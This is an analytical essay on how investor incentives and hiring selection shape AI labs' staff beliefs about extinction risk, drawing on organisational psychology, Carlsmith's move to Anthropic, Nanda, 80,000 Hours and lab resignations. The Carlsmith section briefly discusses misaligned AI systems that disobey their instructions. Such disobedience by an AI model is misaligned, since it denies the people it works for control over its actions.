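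Ordinary investors have a financial reason to prefer founders who won't shut down their companies. Suppose two founders have equally good prospects, but one promises to close her company if her risk estimate passes 5%, while the other has a higher threshold. If everyone thinks there is a 40% chance that the estimate will pass 5%, the first company is worth about 40% less, so the second founder will find it easier to raise money. Extinction has little effect on this comparison because, as thezvi remarks of Anthropic, the company's shares and bonds will perform identically if its technology kills everyone.

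Smaller failures matter to investors because they can hold back sales or bring in regulators. In the L.A. Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), the analyst Trevor Noren says the more immediate question is what model misbehaviour means for Anthropic's ability to grow. Investors may therefore reward safety work that prevents embarrassing accidents more than work aimed at preventing catastrophe.

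Anthropic's founders will keep control after the listing because of their special share. But they still need outside money, since the company has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, by thezvi's count. A founder with full voting control can decide to slow down, but may then struggle to pay for what the company has already ordered.

### Whether the warnings are publicity

Some critics dismiss all these statements as marketing, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful, and talk of distant catastrophe may draw attention away from present harms. If they're right, we can learn almost nothing from founders' stated estimates about why they build AI. Amodei insists that his concerns are genuine.

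Several of the warnings predate the companies they supposedly advertise. Musk had been calling AI a demon for over a year when OpenAI launched. Altman's post also predates OpenAI, but it came only three months before he proposed a new lab to Musk, whose fear of AI was already public. A reader of The Obsolete Newsletter points out that Altman's record would also fit someone who played up the risk of extinction while he needed support and played it down once safety became less profitable. Lovely guesses that Altman did believe what he wrote in 2015.

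Lovely's main reply is that if fear sold AI, the heads of other big technology companies would spread it too, yet nearly all of them play it down. This is persuasive for established companies, which have products to protect and regulators to worry about, but weaker for a start-up that needs to attract talent and money. Private statements are better evidence. An employee at one of the leading labs reported discussing the subject in very private settings with "basically everyone relevant", and told Lovely that the concern was usually genuine.

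Some recent warnings could also deter investors. In its October 2026 share filing, Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developed without enough safeguards and oversight. The filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks of all kinds, compared with 38 pages in the filing from SpaceX, which owns xAI, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Few if any companies have told investors that their product could lead to human extinction, according to a Reuters report cited in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

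But companies must disclose risks when they sell shares, and a warning helps protect them if investors later sue. The filing is therefore weak evidence of what the founders privately believe. Thezvi thinks the filing plays down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and presenting Anthropic as much like a normal company.

The lawsuit that Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups prepared in November 2026 shows the legal risk of speaking publicly about AI's dangers more directly. Their complaint quotes Altman, Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg as evidence that the labs know their products are dangerous, and asks a California court for an injunction. The four men probably didn't expect this when they made their earliest remarks, so the lawsuit can't prove that those remarks were sincere. But it gives the labs' leaders a new reason to be guarded. If their public estimates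 of the danger fall from now on, the cause may be legal advice rather than greater confidence.

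## How labs and recruits choose each other

A founder's beliefs can spread through a company even if the founder never persuades anyone. People who share the beliefs may be more likely to apply, to get an offer and to stay. A few founders who are confident in their lab could then end up with a large staff who share that confidence.

### Attraction, selection and attrition

The organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that organisations behave as they do mainly because of the people in them, as Jackson and Chung (2008) recall in *The People Make the Place Complicated*. In his model, people look for employers that seem to suit them (attraction), employers pick the applicants who seem to fit (selection), and people who turn out not to fit leave (attrition), as some worried lab staff have done. The founder's goals start the cycle by determining whom the organisation appeals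 to. After enough rounds the members resemble one another, and Schneider feared that such organisations would become ingrown and resist change.

Schneider, Smith and colleagues (1998), in *Personality and organizations*, tested the prediction on about 13,000 managers from 142 American organisations who had filled in the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that scores personality on four scales, such as extraversion against introversion. Managers' personalities did differ by organisation. *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality*, a later European study, reports that these differences accounted for 24% of the variance in scores, or 16% after allowing for industry.

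That leaves about three-quarters of the variance among managers of the same organisation. Suppose employers accounted for 24% of the variance in risk estimates in the earlier bell-curve example. A lab one standard deviation more optimistic than the average employer would have a typical estimate of about 5%, compared with 10% overall, but nearly three in ten of its staff would still put the risk above 10%.

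Personality differs from belief about AI, so this evidence is only a rough guide. The European study also found less uniformity than Schneider had feared. It covered 2,745 managers from 165 organisations in 30 countries, and their personalities varied between organisations and countries but not between industry sectors. Measured directly, agreement was relatively low within organisations (10% to 39%) and higher within countries (56% to 68%). However, the average organisation supplied only about 17 managers, and similarity is harder to detect in small groups.

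Some evidence suggests that leaders matter. *Embedding Leader Characteristics* (2005) compared chief executives with 467 employees in 32 organisations and found that people in the same organisation resembled one another. According to the European study, it also found some fit between employees' personalities and their chief executive's.

Evidence on the attrition stage is mixed. In a study of 939 executives in American banks, reviewed in *ASA Theory* (Billsberry, 2004), those who differed most from their colleagues in background, such as age and education, were the most likely to leave. Another study in the same review, of 344 managers in four British organisations, supported attraction and selection but not attrition. The British study also found differences between functions within an organisation. If the same is true of labs, a safety team and a team that trains models could each recruit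 people like themselves, and an average for the whole lab would hide the difference.

### Leaders with strong beliefs

The economist Eric Van den Steen applied similar reasoning to beliefs. In his model (*Organizational Beliefs and Managerial Vision*, 2005), a manager with a strong belief about the right course of action attracts employees who agree.

For example, suppose two labs pay the same salary, and each gives every employee shares that will be worth $1 million if its approach to building AI succeeds. The first lab's leader is committed to approach A and the second's to approach B, and exactly one of them will work. A candidate who gives A a 70% chance expects $700,000 from the first lab's shares and $300,000 from the second's. The second lab would have to pay her another $400,000 to match the first lab's offer.

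Everyone who gives A more than a 50% chance of working therefore joins the first lab. If candidates' estimates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the first lab's staff will give A an average chance of 75% and the second lab's staff will give it 25%, even though nobody has changed their mind. If the two approaches are equally likely to work, both staffs overrate their own lab's chances by an average of 25 percentage points.

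A leader who would toss a coin to choose between A and B offers every candidate a 50% chance of success, whatever the candidate believes. He would have to pay the woman who favours A an extra $200,000 to hire her away from the first lab. Van den Steen shows that a firm can do best by hiring managers with strong beliefs, partly because shared beliefs give it direction. Competition for staff could therefore reward lab leaders who sound sure of their plan over those who admit they may have to abandon it, even if the less certain leaders are better informed.

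Van den Steen (2010), in *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)*, adds the employer's side. People in a firm come to share beliefs because managers screen applicants, employees sort themselves, and managers direct joint learning. A manager who must delegate important decisions has reason to screen, since she expects better decisions from people who share her views. Screening and self-sorting are selection effects, whereas joint learning changes beliefs after people join.

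In Van den Steen's model, the employees who matter most to a firm agree with one another most. Agreement is also greater if the firm is old and successful, leaves big decisions to its staff and has a manager with strong convictions. The leading AI labs are young, but otherwise they fit this description fairly well. Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours that so few people build frontier AI that their personal beliefs can affect very large decisions. If the model is right, the senior researchers who make those decisions should agree with their leaders more than new engineers do. A survey of a whole lab would then understate the agreement among the people with the most influence.

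He also warns that culture and performance may appear linked because success produces the shared culture, not the reverse. A lab with soaring revenue can choose among many applicants, so it can hire people who agree with it. Unanimity at such a lab is poor evidence that its shared beliefs caused the success, and even poorer evidence that it is right about safety.

The models don't imply that people sort themselves by their risk estimates in particular. A candidate can agree with a lab's leader about how to train AI systems without ever having thought about extinction.

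### The path into a lab

Much of the sorting may happen before anyone applies to a lab. In some of the research reviewed in *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality*, occupation had a larger effect on personality than employer did. Someone who finds AI alarming may study another branch of computer science or go into AI safety.

Status can influence that choice. Sun says "doomer", a term for people who expect AI to end in disaster, has become an insult among Silicon Valley's venture capitalists and start-ups. She thinks this steers impressionable young people away from careful work. The label carries less stigma at the frontier labs, where many people hold such views and technical safety research has considerable status. The stigma might therefore affect who enters the technology industry more than who succeeds inside a lab.

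Early recruits also had to believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was possible. Sun, drawing on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis, says that DeepMind initially struggled to raise money because investors thought it crazy to fund scientists who wanted to build superintelligence and had no business plan. Luke Nosek of Founders Fund backed it because he believed that AGI ought to be possible. A recruit in 2026 needs much less conviction than someone who joined DeepMind in 2010, so selection on this belief has probably weakened. The surveys suggested that believing in AGI tends to raise risk estimates.

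Some students commit well before they apply. A friend of Sun's, a doctoral student in AI at Berkeley, told her that about half of her cohort had decided to graduate early to take jobs at AI labs and had chosen dissertation topics that would help them get hired. This is a second-hand account of one cohort, but it shows how a lab's preferences can influence research at a university. Students with strong objections, meanwhile, may never apply, so a comparison of people who accept a lab's offer with people who decline it would miss them and make selection look weaker than it is.

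Where staff recommend friends and former colleagues, recruits will tend to resemble the existing staff. Similarly, the bank study that Billsberry reviews found that executives promoted from inside were more like the existing team than those hired from outside. Referrals could preserve a founder's outlook long after the founder stops interviewing candidates, because the first employees recommend the next ones.

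The effect of job interviews is harder to judge. Sun asked researchers why they build AI, but her account doesn't cover what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI asked them about safety when they applied. Such questions could exclude people at both extremes. An interviewer at a lab that warns of catastrophe might reject both a candidate who laughs at the idea and one who thinks nobody should build the technology.

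In the bell-curve example, rejecting everyone whose estimate is below 1% or above 50% would lower the average only from 10% to 9.5%, but it would exclude nearly a fifth of the pool, including everyone who thinks catastrophe is more likely than not. Mission questions can thus narrow the range of opinion inside a lab without making its staff look optimistic on average. Programming questions could also filter applicants by belief if people who worry about AI have spent less time building it.

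Most people with firm objections have probably dropped out before a lab makes an offer. Sun mentions $100 million pay packages for researchers whom rival labs want to poach. In the earlier formula for people who expect others to build AI anyway, higher pay increases B, so the candidate will accept a larger increase in risk from his own work. Shared values may matter less at this point. Billsberry reviews a study of American students (Judge and Cable, 1997) in which neither perceived nor measured fit with an employer was associated with accepting its offer.

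Small differences at each step add up. In a pool where half the people put the risk at 2% and half at 20%, the average estimate is 11%. If the worried half were 10% less likely to get through each of five steps, they would make up 37% of those hired, and the average estimate among those hired would be 8.7%. A single recruiter probably wouldn't notice a 10% difference at one step.

### What recruits say about their motives

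Sun thinks hope is probably the most common reason lab researchers give for their work. They grant that AI brings harms and risks, but expect it to cure diseases, make goods cheap and free people from work they dislike. She says estimates of a 10% chance that AI kills everybody are not uncommon among them. This hope makes people willing to accept more risk, even if their estimates of that risk are ordinary.

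Many also believe that somebody will build AGI regardless, so their estimates of the overall risk have little bearing on whether they join. Sun often heard people combine this reasoning with a wish for financial security, arguing that if the technology is coming anyway, they might as well help make it safer and get rich too.

The financial motive is especially strong in AI. Many researchers expect the technology to displace huge numbers of workers within a few years, and some fear that anyone without a stake in an AI company will fall into a "permanent underclass". Sun calls the phrase partly an edgy joke that most people don't take literally, but many young workers told her that this fear had led them to seek jobs at AI labs.

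People who want shares as insurance must expect AI to be powerful, so this motive favours those who expect rapid progress. It also slightly favours those who think extinction is unlikely, because the shares have value only if humanity survives. If a recruit's shares would be worth $5 million in that case, their expected value is $4.5 million for someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10%, and $1 million for someone who puts it at 80%. A moderately worried person therefore has almost as much reason to join as an unworried one.

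Sun also knows many independent writers and policy specialists who have left for jobs at AI labs. If the people most willing to work with the labs join them, the critics who remain outside will be more opposed to the labs on average. The gap between insiders and outsiders would widen even if nobody's opinion changed.

Labs have reason to talk about safety when they recruit. Sun says that an executive who cares little about it may pretend to care, because many of the best researchers care a lot. Her example is Google, which made promises about an ethics board and military uses of AI when it bought DeepMind. If she is right, many recruits do care about the danger, and a leader's public worry may partly be a message to job candidates.

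Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2024 is a well-known case of a lab's reputation for safety attracting a recruit. Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future superhuman AI, resigned, saying that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and then took a very similar job at Anthropic. *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) argued that commitment to safety might become an increasingly important factor in hiring, even as experienced researchers were reportedly getting packages of up to $10 million. Lazzaro thought Anthropic had benefited most so far. But Leike was a safety researcher, so his move is weak evidence of how much other engineers care about safety.

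If safety reputation does attract worried people, it may sort them between labs more than it keeps them out of the industry. Suppose two labs each have 100 staff, half of whom estimate the risk at 2% and half at 20%, for an average of 11%. If 30 worried people move from the first lab to the second, and 30 unworried people move the other way, the first lab's average falls to 5.6% and the second's rises to 16.4%. The industry's average is unchanged, but the first lab's staff are now much less worried, which matters if that lab can release a dangerous system alone. Jacob Coxon's contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic would fit such sorting, though the two companies' cultures could also explain it.

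### Recruits with no firm view

One objection is that most engineers choose an employer for good pay, clever colleagues and interesting problems, not for its views on extinction risk, and that many have never settled on a risk estimate.

Research on ordinary job seekers gives the reply some support. Billsberry compared the values of 621 applicants to nine British utility companies with the values of the companies' employees and senior managers, and of people looking for similar work at the same time. Applicants' values fitted the type of work they wanted, but once he controlled for that, they fitted the company they applied to no better than chance would predict. He suggests that familiarity with a company, living near it and exposure to it matter more than Schneider's model allows.

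Experiments also suggest that the attraction stage is weak. In *Do People Make the Place?*, Bretz, Ash and Dreher gave people job offers from two organisations and asked them to accept one. The people who chose one organisation differed from those who chose the other in their need for achievement, but in no other need measured. Cable and Judge (1996), whose work Billsberry reviews, found a correlation of 0.24 between how well job seekers thought an employer's values matched their own and their intention to take the job. The perceived match therefore accounts for about 6% of the variation in that intention.

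Values could matter more to applicants at frontier labs than at utilities. AI labs' leaders have said publicly that their product might kill everyone, and an applicant to an electricity company is unlikely to have read that about its product. The choice of work and the choice of employer also overlap, since only a few companies train the most capable models. If people choose the type of work, as Billsberry found, then selection on values could be strong across the industry even if applicants hardly care which lab hires them.

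Still, the reply is probably right about many recruits, which makes selection on risk estimates considerably weaker. Suppose everyone in the bell-curve example would join for the pay and the work, except those who put the risk above 50%. Only one person in ten would stay out, and the average estimate among the rest would be 7.4%, compared with 1.7% under the uniform 5% threshold.

The missing tenth could still matter more than the average suggests. In a random group of ten people from the whole pool, the most worried person's estimate averages about 60%. In a group of ten from this lab, it averages about 36%. Staff meetings would include many people who think the work is risky but nobody who thinks it will probably end in catastrophe. Colleagues might mistake the most worried person in the room for an extreme case, when many people outside the company are more worried.

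Recruits without a firm view may also acquire one at work. They will hear the arguments from colleagues and managers, some of whom chose the lab because they believed in its approach. The recruits will also have a financial stake in the lab's success. Strong selection among a lab's leaders could therefore affect the opinions of staff who joined for unrelated reasons. Surveys of new recruits would miss this effect because the recruits' views would not yet have changed.

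## Whether worried people who join weaken the selection

People who join a frontier lab mainly to reduce the risk of catastrophe are the main exception to the premise that worried people stay out. They usually raise the average risk estimate inside the company.

### Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published an unusually detailed account of his reasons for making such a choice. He started working in 2019 at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, where he came to lead a team whose research included how dangerous advanced AI might be. In November 2025 he left to help Anthropic design the character of its AI model, Claude.

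Carlsmith thinks there is a double-digit percent chance that frontier AI destroys humanity's entire future. He sees a serious chance that Anthropic itself will cause human extinction or disempowerment, or play an important part in it, and he thinks everyone who chooses to work there should face this. In his view, no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person. He also thinks no developer has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he could think of, which he sums up as either getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem for us.

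He is one of the few builders whose risk estimate and acceptance threshold we can compare. He does not think the medical and economic benefits of advanced AI justify the present risk. He thinks this probably holds even for a purely selfish person, who would do better to wait a few years for safety research to improve. His estimate is therefore above his threshold, so under the simple threshold model he would have stayed out.

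He joined because he does not think the decision to build superintelligence depends on him. The only viable justification he sees for trying to build it is that somebody else may do so anyway. He supports a coordinated and enforced halt until researchers understand far better how to build it safely, which fits this motive. When a reader asked why he had not signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence, he said he was unsure about the call's requirement of strong public support and might still sign.

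Carlsmith thinks a frontier lab can do useful things that outsiders can't, such as studying its own most advanced models for alarming behaviour and publishing the results, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He judges that these benefits outweigh the harm Anthropic does by intensifying the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he adds that a fair comparison must include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He also thinks a particular job at Anthropic could be worth doing even if the company did more harm than good.

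He also describes an objection to the job he took. Most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from systems that disobey their instructions, and writing better instructions would do little about those. He gives this objection some weight but thinks the work is worth trying. Even if someone in his position is right about the danger, their work may do little to reduce it.

### Nanda's test and 80,000 Hours' advice

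Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internal workings of AI models. SMARTmania reports that when Palisade asked why he stays, he said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks. He estimated the chance of extinction at no less than 10%, which he called absurdly high.

A year earlier, Nanda refused to give any estimate in public. He told 80,000 Hours that people anchor too much on prominent researchers' numbers, and that the exact figure made little difference to what he should do. The second reason fits the earlier formula for people who expect others to build AI anyway, in which only their effect on the risk matters. Refusals like his also mean that collections of public estimates will miss some worried builders.

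In *Career update*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini gave a more practical reason for choosing Anthropic. If the job went badly, he could leave after two months and nobody else would be worse off, whereas starting a nonprofit or becoming an academic would require a longer commitment.

Leaving may become harder with time. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) warns that high pay and pay schemes that reward staying lead some staff to remain after they think they should leave. 80,000 Hours substantially revised this advice in August 2024 and has edited it since. It had become more concerned about such jobs over the previous year, according to the article's forum version.

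The organisation's recommendation is "it's complicated". It thinks some jobs in safety research, information security and governance at the labs are among the best available for reducing the risk. It advises people to avoid most other lab jobs, from making models more capable to marketing and fundraising, unless they trust the leaders enough to want the company to succeed. It also advises against work whose main effect is to speed up progress toward transformative AI, though it allows exceptions. The organisation discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.

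### The case for refusing

Critics of joining argue that safety work helps labs build more powerful systems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is widely considered a safety technique. It also helped turn chatbots into products people would pay for, and 80,000 Hours accepts that it arguably sped up the field. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen adds that a company can order its safety researchers to do work they never agreed to do, and fire them if they refuse.

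Nanda replied, in an interview with Robert Wiblin, that safety work that does nothing for a model's capabilities is probably bad safety work. Safety work is meant to make models do what people want, and customers want that too. He would ask whether a project advances safety more than it advances capabilities in general. He also doubts that companies would do the same work unprompted, because they tend to fix problems late and with the most familiar method.

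This is a good defence of individual projects, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a better safety technique can still lead a lab to release a system it would otherwise have held back.

A second objection is that working at a lab will change the views of worried people who join. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted gave this as a reason not to join. The organisation thinks people are unlikely to reverse their views completely, because the leading labs are at least somewhat concerned about the risks, but it advises lab staff to keep friends whose incomes don't depend on the company. Its co-founder Ben Todd still emphasised the influence of peers in May 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*.

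Carlsmith accepts that a lab may be an echo chamber and that his shares in Anthropic give him a conflict of interest. But he declines to promise that nothing he learns there will bring him closer to his colleagues' views. That seems reasonable, since a person inside a lab sees evidence that outsiders don't, and communities of worried people exert social pressure of their own. He also published his views before he started, which very few builders have done, so others can at least check later whether his views have changed.

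Critics also say that worried people who join the labs give them legitimacy. Ellen argues that a lab which looks serious about safety finds it easier to recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and sell its products. A commenter on his post suggested that 80,000 Hours improves labs' reputations by recommending jobs there.

The best reply is to state one's disagreements openly. Carlsmith wrote his account partly to keep people from reading his move as a general endorsement, and he said in it that he worries substantially more about misalignment than the typical member of Anthropic's staff or leadership. He can publish without the company's approval unless he is writing about his work there.

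Other staff may risk more by being this open. In a public discussion, Nanda argued that if lab safety researchers called for a ban on AGI, senior managers might see them as troublemakers and listen to them less. If he is right, safety researchers, whose presence at the labs most reassures the public, have a reason to keep quiet about their more alarming opinions.

### What a refusal changes

Many people defend taking a job at a lab by saying that someone else would otherwise do it. The strength of this defence depends on who that person would be.

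Suppose an engineer's work on more capable models would add 5 units of risk, while her influence on colleagues would remove 3. If the job would otherwise stay empty, she adds 2 units by joining. If the lab would otherwise hire a less skilled and less worried person, who would add 4 units and remove only half a unit, that person would add 3.5 units overall, so she lowers the total by 1.5 by joining. She does harm on balance if the chance that the lab would fill the job with such a person is below 57%.

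Being replaceable reduces the good that a safety researcher does by taking a job. If his work adds 1 unit of risk and removes 3, he lowers the risk by 2 units compared with leaving the post empty. If the next candidate would have lowered it by 1.5, hiring him lowers it by only 0.5 more. People who use replaceability to help excuse a harmful job should therefore also count it against the value of a useful one.

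80,000 Hours considers "someone else would take the job anyway" a weak argument. A job offer suggests that the candidate would do the work better than the next person, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the labs are short of talent, so an extra applicant probably increases the amount of work done. Even if the harm would happen regardless, the organisation sees a strong moral case for not being the one who causes it.

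A commenter on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* disagreed, arguing that if worried people refuse to join, the labs will fill up with people who care less about safety, and each organisation's beliefs will converge on theirs. The commenter even favoured worried people taking jobs improving capabilities, on the grounds that colleagues can dismiss a safety researcher's fears more easily than an engineer's.

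Ellen would rather the labs hire less talented people. He treats refusal as a collective act, in which a whole community and its career advisers would stop endorsing lab jobs and so show the public that they consider the work unacceptable. A few refusals would hardly be noticed, but a large boycott might slow the labs down or draw in regulators. It would also leave the remaining staff less worried than before.

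Some builders would leave if they expected others to do the same. In the discussion Nanda joined, an Anthropic employee who works on capabilities wrote that a worldwide moratorium of several decades would be much better than the present course. The employee would probably quit if large fractions of the staff at other labs felt the same way, but did not believe this was the case. If many builders privately think this way, each may be staying partly because the others have not said so.

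Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researcher, is less sympathetic to companies that reason like this. According to SMARTmania, he thinks that they overestimate how much of the race is a coordination problem, and that they could stop unilaterally.

### A worried minority in one lab

Suppose a lab has 100 staff, of whom 80 put the risk at 2% and 20 put it at 25%. The mean is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 25% = 6.6%, more than three times what it would be without the worried minority. The median is 2% with or without them, so the typical employee is no more worried.

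The mean could even hide the selection completely. If 35 of the 100 staff put the risk at 25%, the mean would be about 10%, the same as the median among AI researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey, but nearly two-thirds of the staff would still say 2%. The median would stay at 2% unless at least half of the staff were worried.

Which figure matters depends on how the lab makes decisions. If staff voted on a release, the 80 would easily outvote the 20. If any employee could delay a release by raising a serious concern, the 20 would matter a great deal. It also matters where the 20 work. Ten people picked at random from this lab would include at least one worried person about nine times in ten, but if all 20 work on the safety team, the group that trains the models has none.

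Suppose one of the 20 at the same lab declined and the lab replaced her with someone drawn from the same mix of candidates. The mean would fall by less than 0.2 percentage points on average. If every worried candidate declined and the lab still filled all the posts, the mean would fall to 2%. Each person can truthfully say that her own refusal would change almost nothing, although together the refusals would remove every worried person from the lab.

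The effect of hiring worried staff also depends on whether they keep their views. If the 20 gradually lowered their estimates from 25% to 15%, the mean would drop from 6.6% to 4.6% without anyone leaving.

### Worried staff who gather at one lab

Suppose there are two such labs, each with 20 worried people among its 100 staff. The second lab's worried people all move to the first, which then has 40, and 20 unworried people move the other way to keep the sizes equal.

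| | First lab | Second lab | Both labs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried staff before the move | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Mean estimate before | 6.6% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Worried staff after the move | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Mean estimate after | 11.2% | 2% | 6.6% |

As in the earlier example of staff moving between labs, the industry average is unchanged, but here the second lab no longer has anyone who puts the risk above 2%. This matters if the least cautious lab determines how fast the others move. Suppose each lab spends one week on extra safety tests for every five worried people on its staff. Before the move, both labs test for four weeks. Afterwards, the first would test for eight weeks and the second for none, which is still four on average. But if the first lab has to match its rival's speed, neither does any extra testing.

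Concentrating worried people at one lab could also help. If it takes 30 of them to win an argument inside a company, 40 split evenly between two labs would win at neither, while all 40 at one lab would win there. That lab might then develop safety methods that the other copies. Whether worried staff should spread out therefore depends on whether a few of them can achieve anything, and on whether the cautious lab leads its rivals or follows them.

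Sensible career advice may encourage this sorting. As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours thinks it is much better to work for a company that acknowledges catastrophic risks and has teams to address them. Its 2024 revision contrasted OpenAI, Anthropic and to some extent Google DeepMind with Meta, which had not expressed such concerns at that time. Anyone following this advice would probably avoid the labs with the fewest worried staff. Carlsmith shared the concern that Anthropic was already taking too much of the AI safety community's talent, but he joined anyway because he thought his particular work would be more useful there and saw some benefits in having like-minded colleagues.

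Nanda wants every frontier lab to have an excellent safety team, whatever its leaders believe. But he told Wiblin that many people would achieve little at a lab with less interest in safety. He would send only those who know how to get things done in an organisation, make their own opportunities, think independently and work comfortably with people they disagree with on important questions. He finds it takes effort to hold views very different from those of the people around him, and he advises anyone who finds this at least as hard as he does not to go. Staying worried may therefore be hardest at the labs that most lack worried staff.

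### How the worried entrants are themselves selected

Like founders who expect their own lab to be safer, people who join to reduce the risk will tend to have overestimated their influence. Suppose worried people's true effects on the risk would follow a bell curve centred on zero, so half would lower it by joining and half would raise it. Suppose also that each person's guess about their own effect is off by an independent error drawn from the same curve. If everyone who expects to lower the risk joins, the entrants will lower it overall, but only by half as much as they expect, and one in four will raise it.

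A commenter on *Selling out to AI companies is bad* suspects that almost everyone overestimates how much they influence others and underestimates how much others influence them, but offers no measurements. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin told Nanda about a more specific doubt from Beth Barnes, who heads METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. She thinks many technical people joined labs hoping to affect management decisions, but spend most of their time on research and may lack the skills to build support inside a company. Nanda saw some truth in this. He said that most people who improve safety at DeepMind do so through research that helps a few senior colleagues argue for changes. People who join expecting to provide that kind of help are less likely to be disappointed than those who expect to steer the company.

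People who join also have to think the problem can be solved. Someone who puts the risk at 95% because they think no existing method could work would see little use in joining a lab's safety team, while someone at 30% who thinks good research could halve the risk has a strong reason to join. Even Carlsmith, who calls his own plan nowhere near good enough, finds it more promising than some prominent critics do. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin in December 2025 that catastrophic misalignment was plausible but unlikely. So a lab's safety staff aren't all as worried as their job titles might suggest.

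If this is common, safety-motivated entrants do more to correct the average risk estimate than to restore the full range of opinion. A lab's mean estimate could be close to that of informed outsiders even if hardly anyone there considers the whole project hopeless. There are exceptions, such as Marcus Williams of OpenAI, whose estimate is 70% for a world without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

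Entrants may also be unusually willing to compromise. Nanda thinks effective safety advisers are people whom decision-makers trust and do not see as ideological. 80,000 Hours wants entrants who are less sensitive than average to social pressure and are financially and psychologically prepared to quit. Few people may be good at both working with colleagues they disagree with and recognising when they should leave. If labs mostly attract and keep people who are good only at the former, their worried staff will object less than equally worried outsiders would.

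O'Callahan (2025), who works at Google, asked colleagues whether the company would follow OpenAI in offering erotic chat. Some said they would quit if it did, and he found it interesting that this was a brighter red line for them than the threat to human existence. They may have a high tolerance for existential risk, think the risk is low, or believe they reduce it by staying. People can't tell themselves that they make erotic chat less likely by working on it, so a worried person could find it easier to resign over that issue. The anecdote doesn't provide enough evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

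Resignations offer a little more evidence. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight, according to SMARTmania. Jacob Coxon left the industry in September 2026. He thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it operates under, though he did not call it fake, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. An equally worried colleague who stays must have more hope for that work, more tolerance of its shortcomings or some other reason to remain.

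Departures like these could undo much of what the entrants add. If a fifth of the worried staff in the lab of 100 left each year and the lab replaced them with people who put the risk at 2%, about eight of the original 20 would remain after four years, and the mean estimate would fall from 6.6% to just under 4%. To prevent this, the lab would need to keep hiring worried people, who would have heard why their predecessors left.

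## Whether worried staff change what the labs do

Employing hundreds of worried people may not change what a lab builds. Their effect depends on who decides whether to train and release models, and on whether those decision-makers listen to them. Executives usually decide, within limits set by investors and governments. In the summer of 2026, for example, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and US officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026).

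### What staff can do

Staff can try to persuade the people in charge, but this may get harder as a company grows. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, recalls that the company was becoming more siloed and its direction harder to influence before she left in 2024. Other current and former lab employees complain in the article that the labs celebrate people who build new models more than those who urge caution.

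Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). But several employees told Mills that executives have lost touch with how severe the risks are (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). If Marks is right, worried staff have to change their leaders' minds about what to do about the danger, which may be harder than convincing them that it exists.

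Staff can also refuse a task, resign or turn down an offer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they rejected why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. Thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may name a practice just to seem a good fit, which would mislead the other companies. This pressure probably works best for improvements that take little effort, since a lab can copy a rival's safety report far more easily than it can halt a training run.

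Speaking publicly also lets worried employees find out how many others agree with them. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former lab employees listed risks that included human extinction. A later letter from Google and OpenAI staff seeking limits on military AI accused the US government of playing the companies off against each other. That strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", they wrote, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits on military AI*. Similarly, the Anthropic employee who would probably quit if enough people at other labs felt the same way needs to know how many of them do.

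A company can write safety rules in advance so that an alarming test result has consequences even when executives feel hopeful, although executives can also rewrite the rules.

### February: Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists safeguards the company must add as its models reach certain levels of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The policy once included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

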